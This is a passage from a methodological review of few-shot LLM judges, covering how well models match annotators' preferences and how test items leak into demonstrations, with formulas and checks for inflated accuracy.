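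There is also evidence that the models' preference was not limited to one technique. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, more tractable and more novel. The models' ratings of novelty correlated with the researchers' labels at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the models' own choices at only −0.22 to 0.12. Those choices mostly followed the models' ratings of importance, which barely predicted the labels. So the models could identify a quality that these researchers valued but gave it little weight when choosing. Examples might correct that, but so might a sentence in the rubric, which would be far shorter and easier to check. Either change would need testing on new pairs, since the correlations come from the same 92.

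The existing labels could help show whether the examples convey a shared standard or personal taste. The other researchers mostly agreed with the label on 63 pairs and disagreed with it on 16. Examples that convey a shared standard should improve accuracy mainly on the 63, while examples that convey personal taste should also improve it on the 16, where following the shared standard gives the wrong answer. The paper reports this split only for prompts without examples, where Fable 5 scored 64% on the 63 pairs and 56% on the 16. The margin of error with 16 pairs is about 25 points, so the test would need more data.

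Another test would swap the codes in the examples, so that R1's verdicts appear under R3's code and R3's under R1's. This would be an easy version of the swapped-annotator control in PersonaJudge, and it would leave the length and content of the prompt almost unchanged. The swap should make the model's predictions worse if it was using R1's record to predict R1, but not if it had only learned the panel's general standard.

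The researchers behind the human figure of 77% gave their own opinions and did not try to guess R1's. A model that learned R1's habits well enough could therefore score above 77% without being a better judge of research than they are.

### Ratings of philosophical arguments

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, asked experts to rate arguments on questions that also lack an agreed answer, in areas such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. The dataset has 951 critiques of short texts, rated from 0 to 1 overall and on qualities such as strength, correctness and clarity. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques and provided 946 of the 1,458 ratings.

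Cooper and colleagues mention few-shot prompting only in connection with a typical model error. One text presents a moral conclusion as following from two facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true. According to a critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts rated this critique between 0 and 0.05 overall, presumably because the premise only reports what someone believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Cooper and colleagues found that few-shot prompts could make models reason much more thoroughly and avoid some of these errors, but they don't report scores with and without examples.

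If they are right, demonstrations can help by showing a model how carefully to think, even when they convey nothing about a particular annotator's standard. But extra reasoning may not be enough, because in their other results, turning on the models' built-in reasoning sometimes improved their ranking of critiques and sometimes made it worse, mostly by small amounts.

Examples could also teach a judge to rely on a critique's authorship and length instead of its quality. In this dataset, the critiques written by models are disproportionately weak, and the long ones written by the researchers are almost always strong. Cooper and colleagues warn that a judge could score well by picking up on such differences, and a handful of rated critiques in the prompt might reveal them.

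The dataset shows how far experts differ. Three colleagues rated some of the same critiques as Cooper, and their ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, 0.151 and 0.159 on a weighted measure that combines the separate scales. GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.204 to 0.211 on the same critiques. It was given no examples of Cooper's ratings, so the comparison doesn't show how closely a model could match Cooper if it had them.

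Discussion brought the experts closer to agreement. Up to six of them rated a sample of 52 critiques and then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences. Before the meetings, the experts' average distances from the group's final mean ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. The mean includes each expert's own final rating, which makes the experts look somewhat closer to it. Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text or different views of how much detail a refutation needs.

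A few disagreements remained. One was over a critique based on the claim that a person born without legs and a person whose government removed their legs at birth are equally unfree. Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, while the three others rated it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A demonstration with Cooper's rating would teach a judge a verdict that most of the group rejected.

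## How test items leak into the examples

A judge's accuracy on labelled test items predicts its accuracy on new items only if the prompt contains no information about the test items' verdicts. This is hard to guarantee with demonstrations, because they usually come from the same set of human verdicts as the test items.

### Six routes from the test to the prompt

The most obvious leak occurs when a test item is itself used as a demonstration. If a team labels 200 summaries, copies four of them into the prompt and tests the judge on all 200, 2% of the test items leak. If software instead picks demonstrations by similarity from a pool that still contains the test set, every item leaks, because each summary is most similar to itself.

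Removing exact copies still leaves near-duplicates. The notice about the swimming pool closing early on Fridays may go up again next month with a new date and get an almost identical summary. *From Noisy Retrieval to Decision Evidence* (2026) uses a sound order, separating the demonstration pool from the test items before picking the eight pool items that share the most words with each test item. This keeps the test items themselves out of the prompt, but a paraphrase of one can still get in. If four demonstrations are drawn at random from a pool of 400, a given near-duplicate appears in 1% of prompts, whereas nearest-neighbour selection will pick it almost every time.

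When a judge compares pairs of outputs, the same output can appear in both a demonstration and a test item. A demonstration might record that Cleo preferred summary P to summary Q, while the test item pairs P with R. The test pair is new, but the demonstration already shows the judge that Cleo liked P.

A test item can also appear in the prompt with another annotator's verdict. For example, the prompt might include Ben's REJECT on the pool summary when the judge has to predict Ana's verdict on it. Ben's verdict is legitimate evidence if he will always have marked an item before the judge does. If the judge will work on items that nobody has marked, including his verdict is leakage and makes the test too easy.

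Human corrections can inflate a judge's score when a team retests the judge on the corrected items. LangSmith adds corrections to later prompts automatically, and LangChain's set-up guide does not mention keeping corrected items out of a retest. Suppose a judge gets 70 of 100 items right, a user corrects the other 30, and each new prompt contains five corrections drawn at random. On average, one in six of the corrected items will then be judged with its own correction in the prompt. A judge that copied those corrections and learned nothing else would rise from 70% to 75%. With nearest-neighbour selection it would reach 100%, because the closest match to each corrected item is its own correction.

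Corrections can also distort the reference labels. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first tended to accept it, even when it was wrong. A user who corrects only the verdicts that look wrong may leave other errors in place, and the retest will count those as correct.

Finally, test items can leak through the choice of demonstrations, even when none of them appears in the prompt. If a team tries 20 sets of demonstrations, scores each on the test set and reports the best, the test verdicts have determined which set goes in the prompt.

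### Test data in pretraining

A separate problem is that a model may have been trained on the test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave base models (those without instruction tuning) a few solved examples and a question from a benchmark. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered the question and then wrote out the benchmark's next questions with their correct answers, although none of them was in the prompt. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a coding test, along with their reference solutions.

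In the formula v = J(I, D, x; θ), test data seen in training affects the weights θ, while test items leaked through demonstrations appear in D. A zero-shot judge has the same weights as a few-shot one, so leakage in training can raise both scores and leave the difference between them roughly unchanged. Leakage through demonstrations raises only the few-shot score, so the whole increase looks like a benefit of the examples. This leakage is also easier to fix, because the team can read its own prompts but usually can't inspect the training data.

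Demonstrations from a benchmark might help a model recognise the benchmark and recall answers that leaked into its training data, which would raise the few-shot score.

### How much leakage inflates accuracy

Let f be the share of test items that leak, a the judge's accuracy on the clean items and c its accuracy on the leaked ones. Out of n items, the judge gets a(1 − f)n clean items and cfn leaked items right. Dividing by n gives

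measured accuracy = (1 − f)a + fc

Suppose a fraction f of the test items leaked, and the judge's accuracy is a on clean items and c on leaked ones. If the leaked items are otherwise as hard as the clean ones, a is also the judge's true accuracy, and leakage inflates the measured accuracy by f(c − a). With f = 0.2, a = 0.60 and c = 0.95, measured accuracy is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67, which is seven points too high. In PersonaJudge, using the target annotator's own examples instead of someone else's added three to four points. With the same a and c, leaking 10% of the items would add 3.5 points.

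*Chasing Shadows* (2025) supports the linear form, though its evidence comes from fine-tuning. The researchers trained models to detect vulnerabilities in code and added growing shares of the test set to the training data. F1 rose almost linearly with the share leaked, and leaking 20% of the test set raised it by 0.08 to 0.11.

The value of c is harder to predict. *Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found that models don't always answer leaked questions correctly, so c can be well below 1. It can also depend on the length of the prompt. For *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026), Zhang, Xu and colleagues wrote close variants of 318 mathematics problems and used each variant, with its solution, as a demonstration for the original. Accuracy was much higher than with unrelated demonstrations or none, even though they had removed variants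 with the same final answer as the original. But when they lengthened the prompt by repeating the demonstration, accuracy eventually fell below the level with no demonstrations.

Copying can also make c lower than a. With three long solutions in the prompt, the small model Ministral-3-8B gave the answer to one of the demonstration problems in 64% of its responses, and its accuracy was 26.5%. With one long solution, it did this in 15% of its responses, and its accuracy was 68.5%. A judge that copied in the same way would do better, because a near-duplicate of an accepted summary usually deserves to be accepted too.

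The formula needs adjusting when the leaked items are unusually easy or hard for the judge. In the example with corrections, the judge had got all the leaked items wrong, so its accuracy on them without leakage was 0%, not 70%. Leaking 5% of the items therefore added five percentage points to its measured accuracy.

### What related verdicts are worth to a judge

Direct measurements of leakage through a judge's demonstrations seem to be rare. The closest is in *From Jack of All Trades to Master of One* (Finkelstein, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), where Gemini 1.5 Pro judged machine translations by marking their errors. By design, its demonstrations were a professional rater's markings of other systems' translations of the same sentence. They never included the translation being judged.

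Two control conditions used the same stock of ratings. One shuffled the demonstrations across test items, and the other took them all from a single different sentence marked by the same rater. The score is F1 on whether each character belongs to an error, from 0 to 100, on the test sets of two annual translation competitions:

| Demonstrations | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, same rater | 51.6 | 35.6 |
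| Shuffled across test items | 34.7 | 24.5 |
| One different sentence, same rater | 27.1 | 20.0 |

The shuffled condition sometimes included the test sentence by chance, which Finkelstein and colleagues suggest may be why it beat the last one.

This design is legitimate for its stated purpose of scoring new translation systems on a fixed set of sentences that people have already rated. But a team could accidentally create the same condition if it split its data by translation instead of by sentence. It would then report 51.6 for a judge that scores somewhere between 27 and 35 on new sentences.

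Little of this advantage came from plain copying. Finkelstein and colleagues built a "Parrot" that marked any text in the test translation that the rater had marked as an error in a demonstration. The Parrot scored 27.6 on English to German and 36.5 on Chinese to English, while the judge scored 45.7 and 57.5. A team that searched only for copied verdicts would therefore miss much of the effect.

The rater's identity mattered as much as the sentence. When the demonstrations used markings of the same sentence from a second round, in which different raters had marked each translation, the scores dropped to 30.8 and 38.8, about the same as with shuffled demonstrations. So another annotator's verdicts on closely related outputs may leak very little when annotators disagree as much as these did.

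### Splitting TASTE by research question

Four of TASTE's proposals appear in ten pairs each. Suppose Baig and colleagues had put a random two-thirds of the pairs among the examples. Take a test pair that contains one of those four proposals. Each of the proposal's nine other pairs has a one-in-three chance of staying out of the examples, so the chance that all nine do is about

(1/3)⁹ = 1/19,683 ≈ 0.00005

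The exact figure is even lower, about 1 in 55,000, because the test set has a fixed size and each pair placed in it leaves less room for the others. On average, six of the nine related pairs would be among the examples.

One of those pairs would usually be enough to show which way a proposal's other pairs go, if the same researcher supplied the labels. The two scores in a pair must differ by at least two points, so a proposal that the researcher scored 4 or 5 can only be paired with one they scored lower, and it always wins. A proposal scored 1 or 2 always loses, and only a 3 can win some pairs and lose others.

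The four recurring proposals account for 40 of the 92 pairs, since no pair contains two of them. If a judge's true accuracy is 55%, about the average with examples and the rubric, and it gets 95% of those 40 pairs right, then with f = 40/92 = 0.43 its measured accuracy is about 72%. That is close to the 77% estimated for human researchers. The other 46 proposals appear about three times each, so they would leak as well.

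Baig and colleagues avoided this leakage by splitting the data by research question. They used 30 questions for the demonstrations and the other 15 for the test, so no proposal could appear in both. Splitting by proposal would not have been enough, because researchers ranked the three proposals for each question together. A prompt containing two of them, with their scores and comments, could hint at the rank of the third.

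Splitting by question can make pairs unusable, because most of them connect two questions and both have to be in the same test set. If 45 questions were divided at random into three test sets of 15, a pair's second question would be in the same set as its first only 14 times in 44, so about 50 of the 74 pairs that connect two questions would be unusable. Baig and colleagues instead chose three overlapping test sets, so that at least one of them contained both questions for every pair. They scored each pair once, with the first split that covered it.

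Similar proposals can still appear in both the examples and the test items. In one case, a model based its prediction partly on R1's low score for a related proposal. An AI agent selected the proposals for variety, with human review, which should limit close matches. Some similarity is also realistic, since a judge in real use would evaluate new proposals that resemble old ones.

### PersonaJudge and the items annotators share

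In PersonaJudge, He and colleagues separated 40 demonstration items from 60 test items, which kept each annotator's test items out of that annotator's prompts. The 700 conversations in each task came from different dialogue threads, which makes near-duplicates less likely.

The researchers do not appear to have separated the items across annotators. Three people judged each conversation. If every conversation had been a test item for all three or for none, each test item would also have had predictions for the other two annotators. The test with swapped annotators needed at least one such prediction and could use only 84.1% of the verdicts. Separate random splits for each person would give almost exactly that figure, because the chance that a conversation is in the demonstration pools of both other annotators is 0.4² = 0.16, which leaves 84%.

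This did no harm in PersonaJudge, because each prompt contained only one person's verdicts and the swapped-annotator control made no new predictions. It would matter if someone merged the pools, for instance to add colleagues' verdicts to a person's own. For 64% of test items (1 − 0.6²), the merged pool would contain at least one colleague's verdict on the same conversation.

He and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how well such a verdict would predict the target annotator's. On harmlessness, 20.2% of verdicts differed from the majority. Each two-to-one split has one dissenter among three annotators, so 60.6% of the items with a majority were split and 39.4% were unanimous. A randomly chosen colleague therefore agreed with the target annotator 39.4 + 60.6/3 = 59.6% of the time. The same calculation gives 53.4% for helpfulness.

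PersonaJudge's accuracy on these items was 49.0% for harmlessness and 52.7% for helpfulness. If retrieval always found another annotator's verdict on the same item when the pool contained one, and the judge copied it, the formula gives an inflation of 0.64 × (0.596 − 0.490), or 6.8 points, on harmlessness and less than half a point on helpfulness. How much the leak matters on a task therefore depends on how often the annotators agree.

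### Picking the best of 64 set-ups

Separate pools don't protect against selection. He and colleagues picked their recommended set-up from 64 by its results on the same test items. If m set-ups are equally good and their measured accuracies vary by chance with standard deviation σ, the best one will on average exceed the true accuracy by

z_m · σ · √(1 − ρ)

Here z_m is the expected maximum of m independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.34 for 64, and ρ is the correlation between the set-ups' errors. This correlation is usually positive because all the set-ups are tested on the same items, and a positive correlation reduces the effect.

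Each PersonaJudge set-up made 21 × 60 = 1,260 predictions for a task. At an accuracy near 50%, σ is at least √(0.25/1,260) = 0.014. The best-scoring of 64 equally accurate set-ups would then look 3.3 points better than it is if their errors were independent, and 2.3 points better if their errors had a correlation of ρ = 0.5. The effect is larger on smaller test sets. On a test with 92 pairs, like TASTE, the best of 64 judges guessing at random would score about 62% on average.

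The real σ was probably larger, because each set-up used a single draw of demonstrations per annotator. For one annotator on harmlessness, average accuracy was 20% with one demonstration, 55% with two, 41% with four and 61% with eight. Such changes are hard to explain by the number of examples alone.

On helpfulness, the highest-scoring set-up reached 56.8%, while the 16 set-ups with rationales and no activity log averaged 53.7%. Even if all 16 were equally good, the best score would be about 2.5 points above the average by chance, so most of that advantage could be luck. On harmlessness, the recommended set-up scored 7.6 points above the average for the same 16, which is harder to attribute to selection.

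He and colleagues report the recommended set-up's gains over zero-shot as significant in "a single planned comparison". That description is hard to accept, because they recommended the set-up after seeing the results of all 64. If none of the 64 had any real effect, about three would still have a p-value below 0.05. They also report a correction for multiple tests, which is a better guide. When they compared every pair of set-ups, 2,016 comparisons per task, no set-up was significantly the best.

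They could reduce the selection effect without any new model calls. For each annotator, they could choose the set-up that did best for the other 20 and record only its accuracy for the annotator left out. A little of the effect would remain because annotators share conversations.

Zhang and colleagues show that a selected prompt can lose most of its gain on new items. They tested programs that have a language model revise its own prompt and then choose among the versions by their scores on a validation set. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, a method called ACE raised the validation score of Qwen3-8B by more than 20 points but its test score by only 0.6. Selection may not explain the whole gap, since the validation items could also have been easier to improve on. Some gains did carry over to the test set, such as the 12.5 points that a method called GEPA added on a retrieval task.

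### Checks for leakage

| Check | Procedure | Sign of leakage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped split | Keep everything that shares a source text, an output or a question on one side, and compare the result with a random split. | The random split gives higher accuracy. | Similar items in different groups can still leak. |
| Near-duplicate search | List the closest demonstrations to each test item and read them. | Some differ from the test item only in wording. | A search for shared words misses some paraphrases. |
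| Removal of shared items | Score the judge again without the test items that have a match. | Accuracy falls. | The remaining items may be harder. |
| Shuffled labels | Shuffle the verdicts among the demonstrations. | Accuracy falls mainly on items with a match. | It can't detect selection on test scores. |
| Final untouched set | Fix the prompt, then test it once on new labels. | Accuracy falls. | The new items may be harder. |

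A near-duplicate search should compare meaning as well as words. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research in which the usual overlap detectors missed paraphrased and translated test items, which still inflated scores.

After finding leaked items, one can rescore a test by removing them or by counting them as wrong. In the earlier example, with 20% of items leaked, removing them gives 60%, which is the judge's true accuracy if the leaked items were as hard as the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* instead counts every leaked item as wrong and keeps the total number of items unchanged. That would give 0.8 × 0.60 = 48%, which is a lower bound on the judge's accuracy rather than an estimate. Removing leaked items can occasionally raise a score, as *Simulating Training Data Leakage* found for models that had answered many of those items wrongly.

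Because a shuffle also hurts a judge that has properly learned an annotator's standard, the team has to score matched and unmatched items separately. A more targeted test reverses the verdict on only one suspicious demonstration. If the judge's verdict on the matching test item also reverses, while its other verdicts stay the same, the judge was relying on that demonstration. Finkelstein and colleagues instead kept the verdicts correct but moved the demonstrations to other test items. Their control measures the total benefit of related examples, including any benefit that doesn't come from copying.

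For a judge that learns from corrections, the simplest way to keep test items out of the examples is to set a cutoff date. The prompt uses only corrections made before that date, and the test uses only items that users first marked after it, preferably without seeing the judge's verdict.

A final untouched set is the only one of these checks that also covers selection. Dietz and colleagues recommend regularly collecting fresh human labels on new topics and having a trusted body keep some topics hidden. The set has to be fairly large. The old and new sets would each need about 360 items for a drop from 67% to 60% to be statistically significant. With 100 items in each, a drop of that size could easily be chance.
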